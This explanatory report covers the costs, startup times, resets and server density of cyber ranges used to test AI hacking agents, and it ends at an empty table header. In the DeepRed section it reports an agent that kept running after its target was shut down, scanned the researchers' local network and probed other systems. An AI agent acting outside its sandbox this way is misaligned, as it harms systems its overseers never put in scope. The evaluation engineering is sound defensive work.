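# Startup time, machine density and cloud cost as limits on repeated AI intrusion trials

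## What does one AI intrusion trial consist of, and what does it cost?

In an AI intrusion trial, an AI agent tries to break into a computer network that evaluators have built as a target. Each trial is one attempt by one agent against a freshly prepared network, from a fixed start to a fixed budget limit. AI companies and government institutes run these trials to find out how much a new model could help a criminal or a hostile state. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023.

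A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same model can take over a network on one attempt and get stuck halfway through an identical copy on the next. Evaluators therefore repeat the trial and report a success rate. More repeats give the experiment more statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size (between two models, say) if that difference exists. But AISI often gets only a brief window with a model before its release, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its test networks.

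### The agent and its token budget

An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, a program that lets the model act. The model itself only reads and writes text. The scaffold gives it a goal and some tools, then runs a loop in which the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's scaffold as general-purpose, with few refinements. For hacking tests, the agent gets the tools of Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system for professional penetration testers.

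The model runs outside the network it attacks. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, also runs outside this sealed-off test environment and sends in each of the model's commands, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The institute gives security as one reason for this arrangement. A trial therefore has two separate costs, one for the model's text and one for the machines under attack.

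The usual limit on a trial is a token budget, the maximum amount of text that the model may read and write. A token is a short chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. McFadyen and colleagues count what the model reads, what it writes, and its intermediate reasoning. Reading adds up fastest because the model rereads the trial's history before each new command. If that history is 100,000 tokens long, a budget of 100 million tokens allows fewer than 1,000 commands. The scaffold occasionally replaces the older part of the history with a summary that the model has written, so that the history doesn't outgrow what the model can take in at once.

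The budget for a trial affects its result as well as its cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the budget cap as a design choice that a single score does not show. An evaluator who stops trials early to save money is therefore measuring something different, and may get a much less alarming result.

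### Containers, virtual machines and cyber ranges

A target machine (many authors say "host") is one computer in the network under attack. Evaluators usually simulate it on a server, the physical or rented machine that does the computing, in one of two main ways.

A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the server's operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory, disks and network connections. The kernel is already running, so starting a container only requires starting a few programs. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that boots its own operating system. It takes longer to start than a container and uses more memory, which lowers density, the number of target machines or whole test networks that one server can run at once.

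Evaluators accept this because they want fidelity, which is how closely a test network behaves like the real networks it represents. Containers that share a Linux kernel can't run Windows, which a great many companies use. In particular, these companies use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and machines in a company network, which requires Windows Server. Whoever controls Active Directory controls most of the company's computers, so real intruders target it.

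A cyber range is a network of several target machines for attack or defence exercises. Its topology is the number of target machines and subnets (sections of the network, often with firewalls between them) and how they connect. Ghanem contrasts ranges with simpler tests, which consist of at most a handful of containers on a flat network, where every container can reach every other and a quick scan shows the agent all of it. AISI decided against adding firewall-like tools to a network of containers because Windows and realistic security monitoring would still have been hard to support. Instead, it builds each range from virtual machines (VMs) on its own powerful servers, which run a hypervisor, the software that divides a computer among VMs.

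Most academic work tests the agent against a single machine. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on AI-driven hacking and found only two that set the agent against a whole network. Nine of the 18 test set-ups in these papers used virtual machines, mostly one at a time, and three used containers.

### A small task and a large range

At the small end of the scale, an AI intrusion trial is a capture-the-flag task with a single container as its target. Capture-the-flag is a security training game in which the player exploits a weakness in a computer to find a hidden string of text, the flag, and wins by submitting it. For example, one container might hold a faulty web application and a flag somewhere on its disk, while the agent's commands run from a second container.

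AISI has a large suite of "narrow" tasks, which its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes as self-contained exercises in skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens in its long-run comparisons and acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. These trials can be short. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, where a human expert might need about 12 hours.

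The large case is The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as having 32 steps, four subnets and about 20 target machines, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, as if someone had already stolen an employee's password. It must explore, collect more passwords and privileges, and move between machines until it can steal data from an internal database. The budget is 100 million tokens, 40 times that of the small task. Using all of it cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

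The security company SpecterOps designed and built the range with AISI, and SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* includes AISI's thanks for the work. The company also hosts ranges that it rents out, and it runs several copies at once for customers who want many trials.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company would be. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that nobody defends the network and that the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Several models have now completed it, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it a "small, weakly defended company network". The same post introduces Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The Last Ones is still more useful for comparing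 costs, because AISI has published results on it for models from GPT-4o onwards.

### The stages of a trial

A trial goes through six stages, and the model takes part in only one of them.

The first is provisioning, when software reads a description of the network and creates the machines. With AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, a free software package, the evaluator writes one configuration file for the evaluation and another for the infrastructure it needs. The infrastructure file can be a few lines long for the capture-the-flag task, but for a range it has to cover every subnet, every machine and the software on each machine. Palmer and Chen, writing for the security company Elastic, show a similar method with Ludus, a tool that deploys an entire range of VMs, including Windows Server machines, from one file.

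Then the machines boot. A container requires almost no work at this point, while each VM has to load an operating system from its virtual disk. If 20 VMs start together on one server, they compete for the same disks and processors.

A machine may not be ready as soon as it boots. A database may still be loading, and a Windows machine can't check an employee's password until the machine that runs Active Directory responds. If the agent starts too early, the intended attack won't work yet, and the evaluator may record a failure that the model didn't cause. A careful evaluator has the software test each service before the clock starts. Inspect Cyber also encourages evaluators to verify that a task is solvable, which they can do by replaying a known solution.

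The attack comes fourth. It lasts until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its token budget or hits another limit. McFadyen and colleagues report that in AISI's cyber tests, the agent learns whether it has completed the task but gets no hints about partial progress.

Scoring a flag takes almost no time, since the software only compares two strings. On The Last Ones, AISI counts how many of the 32 steps the agent completed, so an incomplete attempt still yields information. Evaluators may also read the logs to see where the agent got stuck, and Ghanem mentions automatic graders for this, which become useful with hundreds or thousands of trials. The machines can be shut down before any of this unless the score depends on their state, for instance on whether the agent actually changed a setting in a simulated industrial plant.

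The last stage is the reset, which returns the range to its exact starting state before the next trial. An intruder leaves traces such as new accounts, changed passwords, crashed services, and stolen credentials in a temporary folder. If the next agent found them, its trial would no longer be independent of the one before. The evaluator resets a container by deleting it and starting another from the same template. With VMs, the evaluator either destroys and rebuilds the whole range or restores a snapshot, which is a saved disk or memory state.

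### The cost of a valid trial

All of this fits into one formula for the cost of a trial that yields a usable result:

C = (M + h × p + L + B ÷ N) ÷ (1 − f)

- C is the cost per valid trial.
- M is the price of the tokens that the model reads and writes in one trial.
- h is the number of machine-hours, and p is the price of one machine-hour.
- L is the cost of software licences per trial, chiefly for Windows.
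- B is the one-off cost of building the range, and N is the number of trials that evaluators start on it over its lifetime.
- f is the share of trials lost to faults.

The machine-hours include setup and reset as well as the attack. They also depend on density, so if one server runs four ranges at once, each range uses 15 minutes of server time per hour. The model is idle while a range boots, so a slow start increases the machine cost, h × p, but does not change the model cost, M.

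The cost of a trial includes a share of the cost of building the range. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI has not put a price on that work, so this example uses an invented figure of $100,000 for a range. Each trial uses $85 of tokens, 12 machine-hours at $2 each and $5 of licences, and one trial in 12 is lost. A valid trial then costs about $1,215 if evaluators start 100 trials on the range, and about $233 if they start 1,000. The number of trials depends on how long the range stays difficult enough to be worth using, which can be a short time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its trials the first time AISI tested it, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to last much longer.

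The rate of one lost trial in 12 comes from a real case, in which an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth trial of GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, on the same range, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin gives the median cost of a solve by that model as $429. Dividing by 11/12 raises it 9 percent, to $468. That is slightly too high if the fault struck early, because this calculation counts a lost trial at full cost. Faults may also not appear in published results. In their main experiments, which covered subjects other than hacking, McFadyen and colleagues repeated every trial in which a single call to the model ran past 90 minutes, and their data include only the repeats.

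### Trials per day

The second formula gives the speed:

T = R × 24 ÷ (s + a + r)

T is the number of trials per day, and R is the number of ranges running in parallel. Setup takes s hours (provisioning, booting and waiting until the services are ready), the attack takes a hours, and the reset takes r hours, including any scoring that needs the machines.

Suppose setup takes five minutes, reset is instant, and an agent needs ten minutes for a capture-the-flag task. Each trial then occupies a container for 15 minutes, so one container can run 96 trials a day. With instant setup it could run 144, so the five-minute setup reduces daily output by a third. AISI's comparison of open and closed models used 70 narrow tasks with five attempts at each, or 350 trials per model. If each attempt took ten minutes and the trials ran one after another, they would take 3.6 days with the setup time and 2.4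 days without it.

If the attack lasts ten hours, the same five minutes of setup reduce the output from 2.40 trials a day to 2.38, a loss of less than 1 percent. Even a full hour of setup would leave 2.18 trials a day, so for long attacks an evaluator needs more ranges running in parallel.

AISI's schedule for Zero Energy supports this. Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. The median solve took 15.4 hours, so twelve trials of that length would take 185 hours, but four full days have only 96. AISI must have run at least two copies of the range at the same time, and probably more.

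Setup takes up a larger share of each trial as models get faster. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy. Assuming a similar range took an hour to set up, setup would make up about 2 percent of each cycle with GPT-6 Astra and 6 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. In the trial that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in 5 hours and 18 minutes, it would have been 16 percent.

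## How long does a test network take to start and to reset?

A test network can be ready in under a second or take three hours, depending mostly on how much of the work evaluators did beforehand. Published timings cover four different cases:

| Case | What already exists | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|
| Build from scratch | A plain operating system, or an installer for one | Install and configure everything |
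| Boot from a prepared image | A template disk with the software installed | Create a new machine from the template, boot it and finish its individual settings |
| Restore a disk snapshot | The finished disk of this particular machine | Boot it |
| Resume a memory snapshot | The finished disk and the contents of memory | Let the machine carry on from the saved moment |

Evaluators reset a network by going back to one of these starting points, so most of the timings below apply to resets too.

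### Starting a container

When it starts a container, Docker, the best-known container software, first checks the server for the container's image, which holds a program and the libraries it needs. If the image isn't there, Docker downloads and unpacks it. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (Gurramkonda, Malla and colleagues, 2026), a review of published comparisons, puts typical images at tens or hundreds of megabytes. A 500-megabyte image takes at least four seconds to download at one gigabit per second, but it then stays on the server for later trials.

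Docker adds an empty writable layer on top of the image so the container can change files without altering the image. The Linux kernel gives the container its own view of processes, files and network connections, and limits its share of memory and processor time. Then the program starts. This can take milliseconds, although a large database may need much longer to load its data. A reset discards the writable layer and repeats these steps.

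### Starting a virtual machine

A VM needs a disk before it can boot, either a full copy of an image or a clone that shares data with the image. The hypervisor then sets aside memory and starts the virtual firmware. The firmware finds the boot loader, which loads the kernel. The kernel detects the virtual hardware, opens the disk and starts the system's services, including the one that connects the VM to the network. The program under attack can start only after these steps.

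In a cloud, the provider also has to choose a server and assign a network address. Depot's *Making EC2 boot time 8x faster* breaks down a launch on EC2, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) virtual machine rental service. Depot, which runs software builds for other companies, needed nearly 40 seconds from the request to a working Linux machine. Much of the delay came from the disk. AWS creates it almost at once but leaves the data in a separate storage service until the machine first reads it. On the first boot, the kernel took five seconds, and the program that starts Linux services took another five to read its settings. When Depot stopped the machine and started it again, those files were already on the disk. The two steps together then took less than 400 milliseconds, and the whole start took under five seconds.

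Older comparisons of containers and VMs often ignore the effect of preparing them in advance. Gurramkonda and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Raj and Nath in which a container with a ready-made web application started and stopped in milliseconds, while a VM took seconds. But they warn that some studies compared a container whose image was already on the server with a VM booting for the first time. Evaluators start the same network hundreds of times, so it is fairer for them to compare a prepared container with a prepared VM. A prepared Linux VM is still slower, but only by a few seconds.

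Windows takes much longer to start. A new Windows machine on EC2 reboots several times during its first launch, which often takes 15 minutes or more, according to AWS's *Configure your Amazon EC2 Windows instance*. The launch is slow because each Windows machine needs its own identity. Before turning a Windows disk into an image, administrators usually run Sysprep, a Microsoft tool that removes the machine's name, security identifier and other unique settings. Each machine created from the image must then generate new ones, detect its hardware and complete the first-time setup.

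Skipping Sysprep saves some of this time. A user in the AWS forum thread *any speed benefit to using windows fast launch vs simply skipping sysprep* reported start-up times of about eight minutes without it. AWS also offers Fast Launch, a feature with no fee of its own that completes the first-time setup in advance. AWS says in *Use EC2 Fast Launch for your Windows instances* that this makes launches up to 65 percent faster. If that means 65 percent less time, a 15-minute launch could drop to a little over five minutes, which is still about eight times as long as Depot's Linux machine took before any optimization.

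### Building a Windows domain

After five Windows machines boot, they still have to form a domain to work as a company network. A domain is a group of machines that share one Active Directory database of accounts. A server called a domain controller holds the database and checks passwords. The other machines, called members, rely on it to decide who may log in. A large company may have several domains, with trust relationships that let users of one domain work in another.

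The standard Active Directory practice network is Game of Active Directory (GOAD), which the security company Orange Cyberdefense maintains. It is deliberately vulnerable and has five VMs in three domains, as dos Santos describes in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026). Three of the VMs are domain controllers and two are member servers.

Evaluators can't simply build the five machines side by side. *Ansible Playbook*, a set of installation notes for GOAD, divides the configuration into stages that must run in a fixed order:

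1. Prepare the running machines and install software on them.
2. Create the main domains and the child domain, and enrol the member servers.
3. Create the trust relationships between domains.
4. Fill the domains with data.

A machine can't join a domain until the domain controller responds, and it normally finds the controller through a name service that runs on the controller. The child domain needs its parent domain to be running, and a trust relationship needs both domains to be working. Turning a server into a controller and joining a domain both require a reboot, so one slow machine can delay the others.

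A complete build takes two to three hours. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) gives that estimate for a fast desktop computer with 192 gigabytes of memory, and *How to Run NodeZero® vs. GOAD* (Sunkavally, 2025) gives the same one for AWS. Both figures are rough, but their agreement suggests that a more powerful server would not shorten the build much. Installers, reboots and one machine waiting for another probably take up much of the time.

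Building from scratch is also unreliable. In *Proxmox Lab*, a guide to installing GOAD on a private server, the first attempt at configuration failed because it began before Windows had finished booting. Happe and Cito had to remove a database tool from the installation because Microsoft no longer offered the download, so their GOAD differed slightly from earlier ones. Sunkavally found that one of the planned weaknesses was missing from a domain controller until he restarted it, a fault that would not have shown up in a check that all five machines were running.

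Happe and Cito nevertheless recommend rebuilding GOAD after every trial because their agent's actions can be destructive. They limited each trial to two hours and ran six trials for each of five model configurations. Building the network takes two and a half hours, so each trial occupies it for four and a half hours, which allows 5.3 trials a day. Run in sequence, all 30 trials would take 135 hours, including 75 hours of building. If a range took as long to build as GOAD and the attack lasted 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, building would still take 14 percent of each cycle.

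### Disk snapshots and clones

Evaluators can avoid most of this building by doing it once and saving the result. When they take a disk snapshot, the hypervisor stops writing to the original disk and puts all later changes in a separate file, a method called copy-on-write. To restore the snapshot, it discards that file and doesn't have to copy the disk, so most of the wait is for the machines to boot and their services to start. The controllers should start first here too.

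Copy-on-write also makes it quick to clone a range several times. Each clone reads from one shared disk and stores only its own changes. The disks of Happe and Cito's GOAD held 103 gigabytes. At 125 megabytes per second, the default speed of the cloud disks in Depot's example, a full copy would take nearly 14 minutes, whereas a clone is available almost at once. But ten clones booting together all read from the same disk and slow one another down.

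Clones of a finished domain have identical names, addresses and security identifiers, so evaluators put each copy of the range on its own isolated network to keep the duplicates from conflicting. Sysprep can't fix the duplication, because it removes a member machine from its domain and Microsoft doesn't support it on domain controllers. It should run before the machines form a domain. Palmer and Chen's *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs*, for example, runs it on each of the five Windows machines at that stage.

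Ludus, the tool that Palmer and Chen used, can also do the resets. By default, it takes a snapshot of each machine when the user switches the range to testing mode and restores the snapshots when testing ends. Palmer and Chen turned this off for the Kali Linux machine they attacked from. A human tester may want to keep notes and tools on that machine, but in AI trials it needs a reset too.

Snapshots in remote storage take longer to restore. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has to download and decompress a disk before it can restart one of its sandboxes, the isolated machines where customers run code. Decompressing several parts of the disk at once made decompression two to four times as fast, and starting decompression during the download halved the remaining time. An evaluator with a single powerful server can avoid this delay by keeping the snapshots on it.

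### DeepRed

DeepRed, a set of hacking tests, uses snapshots in this way. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on ten capture-the-flag challenges, each consisting of one target VM. They chose VMs because many public challenges come as VM images, some attacks exploit the kernel itself, and a shared kernel would isolate the agent less securely.

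Before each trial, DeepRed boots a clean snapshot of a Kali Linux machine and connects it to the target over a private network. The agent works from the Kali machine for up to 60 steps. DeepRed then saves the commands and output, restores the Kali snapshot to remove everything the agent left behind, and resets or reloads the target.

With three trials per model and challenge, the experiment needed 300 of these cycles. If each reset took one minute, they would take five hours in total. Al-Kaswan and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have run more trials but lacked the time and money. The resets can't have been the main obstacle, since each trial also used millions of tokens.

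A reset has to stop the agent as well as the machines. In one trial, DeepRed shut down the target, but the agent kept running on the researchers' computer, where it scanned the local network and began probing other systems. Al-Kaswan and colleagues stopped it and fixed the fault.

Earlier researchers often rebuilt their targets. In *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a program created and configured new Debian Linux VMs for every run, let the agent attack them, and then destroyed them. Rebuilding keeps trials as independent as snapshots do. It is practical for small Linux machines, but much less so for a domain that takes hours to configure.

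### Memory snapshots

Restoring a memory snapshot also avoids the boot. The snapshot contains the machine's memory and the state of its processors and virtual devices, so programs continue from where they stopped. Void-Box's *Snapshots*, the manual for a tool that runs small VMs, explains how a restore can take less than a second. The tool links the saved memory file to the new machine and loads each part only when a program needs it. The machine gets its own copy of any part that it changes. Void-Box can also save only the parts that have changed since an earlier snapshot.

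*HAVE* (2026), a study of software weaknesses in virtual copies of industrial controllers, reports that restoring a snapshot before each trial took an average of 98 milliseconds. The snapshot had the vulnerable program already loaded, and the machine had two gigabytes of memory and ran on an ordinary eight-core server. GOAD has five machines that together use ten times as much memory, so restoring it would take longer, and it might run slowly for the first few minutes while Windows loaded the rest of its memory. Restoring it should still be far quicker than booting five Windows machines and waiting for their services to start.

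Memory snapshots of Windows machines can also preserve the credentials of logged-in users, which Windows keeps in memory. Attackers commonly steal these to move from one machine to the next. Palmer and Chen's example attack includes an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password that Windows accepts in some logins) left in memory after a support session. After a restore from disk, memory starts empty, so the evaluator needs a script that logs in simulated users again, or the agent may not find the credentials it is supposed to steal.

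### Faults after a restore

One problem with preserving the contents of memory is that a resumed machine's clock continues from the time of the snapshot until some service corrects it. Kerberos, the main login protocol in Active Directory, by default rejects requests if two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes. Logins still work if the whole range resumes with the same wrong time, but they fail if some machines correct their clocks and others don't, or if the agent's own machine has today's date while the domain's machines are still set to last week. Evaluators can prevent this by setting all the clocks to the same time before the trial.

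Correcting the clocks may cause Kerberos tickets to expire. Kerberos gives a logged-in user a ticket that proves the user's identity to other machines and lasts ten hours by default. Evaluators might leave an administrator logged in so that the agent can steal the ticket. If they resume the snapshot a day later and correct the time, the ticket will have expired, and the agent can no longer use a planned attack route. The evaluators then have to log the administrator in again or keep the whole range at its old time.

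Restoring a snapshot can also break the trust between a member and its domain. Each member has a password, which it changes every 30 days by default, and the controller stores a matching copy. If evaluators restore a member to a state before the last change but not the controller, the two passwords may no longer match, and domain users can't log in to that machine. Restoring a single controller can be worse, because controllers number their changes so that the others can track which ones they have received, and an old snapshot sets the numbering back. Since Windows Server 2012, a controller can detect that it has been restored if the hypervisor supports this. The simplest protection against both problems is to take snapshots of all machines together and always restore the complete set.

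Two copies resumed from one memory snapshot also start with the same values for data that should be unique. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, which announces a new type of small VM, warns that programs may need adjusting if they generate unique content, open network connections or load short-lived data before the snapshot. A target web server, for example, might give out the same session codes in every trial.

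Prepared Windows images also expire. GOAD uses free evaluation versions of Windows, which are valid for 180 days, and Happe and Cito say this is why nobody can distribute GOAD as ready-made images. Evaluators who rely on these versions have to rebuild the network about twice a year and then check that the new one is as difficult as the old one.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a strict test of whether a restore has worked. The researchers restored five clones from each snapshot of a benchmark environment and compared their SHA-256 hashes, short codes that change if any of the data changes. All 144 checks passed. To check the method, they made 45 deliberate changes, such as removing the last message, and the test detected every one. But it can't detect anything that the snapshot omitted.

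This test suits a simple software environment, but running Windows machines begin to differ as soon as they resume, because they write logs and exchange messages. Evaluators therefore have to check whether the network works as intended. Dreadnode's *DreadGOAD*, a modified version of GOAD, has commands to check the health of each machine, the trust relationships and the planted weaknesses. It can also create variants with new names for users and machines but the same attack routes, which would make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering published solutions. The names appear throughout the domain, so each variant probably needs its own build and snapshots.

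### Ranges in reserve

Evaluators can also avoid the wait by preparing the next range during the current trial. The number of ranges they must have in preparation is the setup time divided by the average time between trial endings. If ten two-hour trials run in parallel, one ends every 12 minutes on average. If a new range takes two and a half hours to build, 12 or 13 must be under construction at any time, which is more than the number in use. If a restore takes ten minutes, one is enough.

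Once a range is built, it can be kept running or stopped until it is needed. A running range is available immediately, but it occupies memory and costs money while idle. A stopped range mainly takes up disk space, but it has to boot before use. Depot got its launch time down to five seconds by starting each machine once, which takes less than 30 seconds, then stopping it and keeping it until a customer needs it. AWS has a similar service, warm pools, but Depot found that it could take more than a minute to react. That is too slow for a software build, but it would add less than one percent to a two-hour attack. In intrusion trials, each machine prepared this way can be used for only one attempt, because stopping it does not undo the agent's changes to the disk.

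AWS's Fast Launch also keeps a reserve of Windows disks that have completed their first-time setup. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot Windows EC2 Fast Launch*, AWS deletes each disk after one use and allows 30 minutes to prepare a replacement. The default is five launches per hour, just enough for one copy of GOAD's five machines if they all use the same version of Windows. If an evaluator launches ten copies at once without raising that number, then by AWS's account 45 of the 50 machines go through the normal process and take 15 minutes or more.

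Even with enough disks in reserve, Fast Launch supplies only blank Windows machines. It might save ten minutes of a two-to-three-hour build, and the evaluator would still have to create the domains. Keeping finished domains in reserve saves far more time, and some companies will do this for the evaluator. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios for immediate deployment, with several ranges running at once.

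A range that has been running unused for a week differs slightly from one started an hour ago. Its logs are longer, some passwords may have changed and scheduled tasks have run many times. Testing one model on new ranges and another on old ones could distort the comparison. Evaluators can avoid this by assigning ranges to models at random or discarding those above a certain age.

### Lightweight virtual machines

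Firecracker, which AWS developed, starts VMs quickly by leaving out most of the virtual hardware of an ordinary PC. Each VM still has its own kernel, so it isolates an agent better than a container does. In June 2026 AWS used Firecracker for its Lambda MicroVMs service. The customer supplies the same kind of build file as for a Docker container. AWS runs the file once, starts the application and takes a snapshot of disk and memory. Every later machine resumes from that snapshot. AWS lists evaluating AI agents, with a fresh environment for every run, among the intended uses.

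*I tried launching a Claude Managed Agents sandbox on AWS* (Iwata, 2026) reports a test in which the function that launched a MicroVM ran for 1.1 seconds. The function had first taken 3.2 seconds to start because nobody had used it recently. The 1.1 seconds is a single measurement of the launch request, so the MicroVM may have taken slightly longer to begin useful work.

MicroVMs can't replace the machines in a range like GOAD. They run on ARM processors, but Windows Server requires x86 processors, and Iwata's machine ran Linux. Incoming connections have to use HTTPS, so an agent couldn't scan the machine or attack its other services as it would on an office network. AWS also limits each MicroVM to 32 gigabytes of disk and eight hours of running time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy took almost twice that long.

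MicroVMs are better suited to a capture-the-flag task that targets a vulnerable Linux web application. Each MicroVM would start nearly as fast as a container and give its trial a separate kernel. The evaluator would have to make sure the flaw also exists on ARM, since attacks that corrupt a program's memory often depend on the type of processor.

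## How many target machines fit on one server?

The number of trials that evaluators can run in a day depends mainly on how many ranges run in parallel, which in turn depends on how many target machines fit on a server. A server with 64 processor threads and about 250 gigabytes of memory could hold roughly 690 containers, 220 small Linux VMs or 55 Windows VMs. These estimates are based on the memory that comparable machines use, because memory usually runs out first.

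### The limits on density

If more programs are ready to run than the processor can run at once, the operating system switches between them many times a second, and everything slows down a little. Memory is harder to share because a program needs to keep its data there even while it does nothing. A database that nobody has queried for an hour still occupies most of the memory it took when it started. Once memory is full, the server has to move some data to disk, which is far slower, or kill a program.

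University hacking courses run into this limit too. Do's *CTF Framework for Ethical Hacking Education* describes a course whose VMs ran continuously and reached the memory limit. Do's replacement uses containers and runs on a single server. In *GoibhniUWE*, Mills, White and Legg (2024) tried to run Splunk Attack Range, a VM-based range with security monitoring, in 8 gigabytes of memory, and the machine crashed twice. With 12 gigabytes and twice as many processors, the range ran, but only without its Windows server.

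Disk space can run out before memory if every machine has its own full disk. In *A Practical Evaluation of KYPO Cyber Range Capacity and Resource Constraints*, Bokri (2025) tested an open-source range platform on a server with 56 processor threads, 251 gigabytes of memory and 1.7 terabytes of disk. Each range had four small Linux VMs, with a combined 4 gigabytes of memory and 41 gigabytes of disk. At 30 ranges, or 120 VMs, the disk was full, but the server still had spare memory, processor capacity and network addresses. The ranges used about 1.2 terabytes, and four large VMs and stored images used much of the rest. Copy-on-write clones could have avoided most of the ranges' disk use, since nearly all of the 120 disks held the same data.

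Disk speed matters most when many machines boot together. Suppose 40 Windows VMs each read 2 gigabytes while booting. A cloud disk at 125 megabytes per second would take almost 11 minutes to supply the data, while a local drive at 3 gigabytes per second would take less than half a minute. Stefan and Chitu's *Dynamic cyber range solution* lists storage bottlenecks among the main challenges of a system that had to run more than 100 networks of five to seven VMs at once.

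Evaluators can easily overlook the limit on network addresses. Docker gives each virtual network its own block of addresses, and its default settings provide enough blocks for about 30 networks. If a range has five subnets, the seventh copy fails to start even if most of the memory is free. Configuring smaller blocks solves this. Ranges with fixed addresses are harder to copy because Docker does not allow networks on the same server to have overlapping addresses, so the evaluator has to renumber each copy or put it in its own VM.

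### Why a container needs less memory

Each VM's operating system takes up memory because, as Gurramkonda and colleagues point out, it duplicates the kernel and background services. A Linux VM that serves a single website also runs its own programs for logging, scheduled tasks, network settings and remote login. A Windows VM runs many more, including a virus scanner and an update service. Each kernel also keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory, so 20 VMs may hold 20 copies of the same system files.

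A container runs little besides the application, and if several containers come from the same image, the shared kernel can keep a single copy of each program file in memory for all of them. But each container still needs memory for its own data, so the amount of memory saved over a VM depends on the application. A small web server may need a tenth as much memory in a container as in a VM, while a large Java application may need several gigabytes in either.

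### Measured comparisons

An early experiment in *Evaluation of Vulnerability Reproducibility in Container-Based Cyber Range* (Nakata and Otsuka, 2020) compared the resources used by VMs and containers. The VM, meant to serve as an office computer in a range, ran Ubuntu Linux with one gigabyte of memory. The container had the same version of Ubuntu and the same desktop software. As the number of copies increased, the containers used less than a tenth as much memory, processor time and storage as the VMs.

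The advantage looked smaller a year later, when Nakata and Otsuka compared whole ranges in *CyExec∗*. They ran their container-based range, also called CyExec∗, on the same hardware as SecGen, a program that generates vulnerable VMs. CyExec∗ used less than half of SecGen's memory and less than a third of its processor time, but each copy of CyExec∗ had six containers, while each copy of SecGen had one VM. Per machine, the containers used less than a twelfth of the memory, which fits the first experiment. This per-machine figure overstates the containers' advantage, because SecGen's VM ran several services that a container-based range would normally divide among several containers.

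Mills and colleagues ran their own container range, GoibhniUWE, in a VM with 8 gigabytes of memory and four processors. Ten containers used 3.2 gigabytes, and 16 used 5.1. In an eight-hour hacking contest with up to 12 attackers at a time, 12 containers used 4.2 gigabytes. Each container therefore used between 0.32 and 0.35 gigabytes, including its share of the memory used by the VM's operating system.

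Simpler containers need less memory. In *The Cyber Range Lite*, Martucci, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) gave 42 students and eight guests a container range each, all on one server with 40 cores and 755 gigabytes of memory. The server used about 100 gigabytes of memory on average, or 2 gigabytes per range if all 50 were running. Each range had 21 services, so a container used about 95 megabytes if each service had one container.

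The previous range used VMs, and students had to share it. They found each other's flags and leftovers. The machines lagged and crashed, and staff restored them all every 12 to 24 hours. Evaluators could save memory by letting several AI agents attack one range at once, but the trials would no longer be independent.

### A worked example

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, tested AI agents against eight simulated company networks, each made of 15 to 23 containers. Their server had 64 processor threads, 247 gibibytes of memory and a two-terabyte disk. (A gibibyte is 7 percent more than a gigabyte, which is too small a difference to matter here.) Suppose an evaluator sets aside 27 gigabytes for the server's own software and for the machines from which the agents attack. That leaves 220 gigabytes for target machines. The number of copies that fit is:

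R = U ÷ (n × m), rounded down

- R is the number of ranges that can run in parallel.
- U is the memory available for target machines, here 220 gigabytes.
- n is the number of target machines in a range, here 20.
- m is the memory that each machine needs.

For containers, m is 0.32 gigabytes, based on measurements by Mills and colleagues. For Linux VMs it is 1 gigabyte, the average in Bokri's ranges and the amount Nakata and Otsuka gave their Ubuntu machine. For Windows VMs it is 4 gigabytes. GOAD's five Windows machines use 20 gigabytes in total, and Mills and colleagues report that DetectionLab, an older practice network of four VMs, mostly Windows, needs at least 16.

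To convert copies into trials per day, this example assumes that each attack lasts 85 minutes, the average for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the networks in AgentCyberRange when it received no hints. It also assumes that setup and reset together take one minute for containers, five minutes for prepared Linux VMs and 15 for a prepared Windows domain. The container figure is based on the average reset time of 30 seconds that Martucci and colleagues report.

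| Target machines | Memory per machine | Memory per range | Parallel ranges | Trials per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
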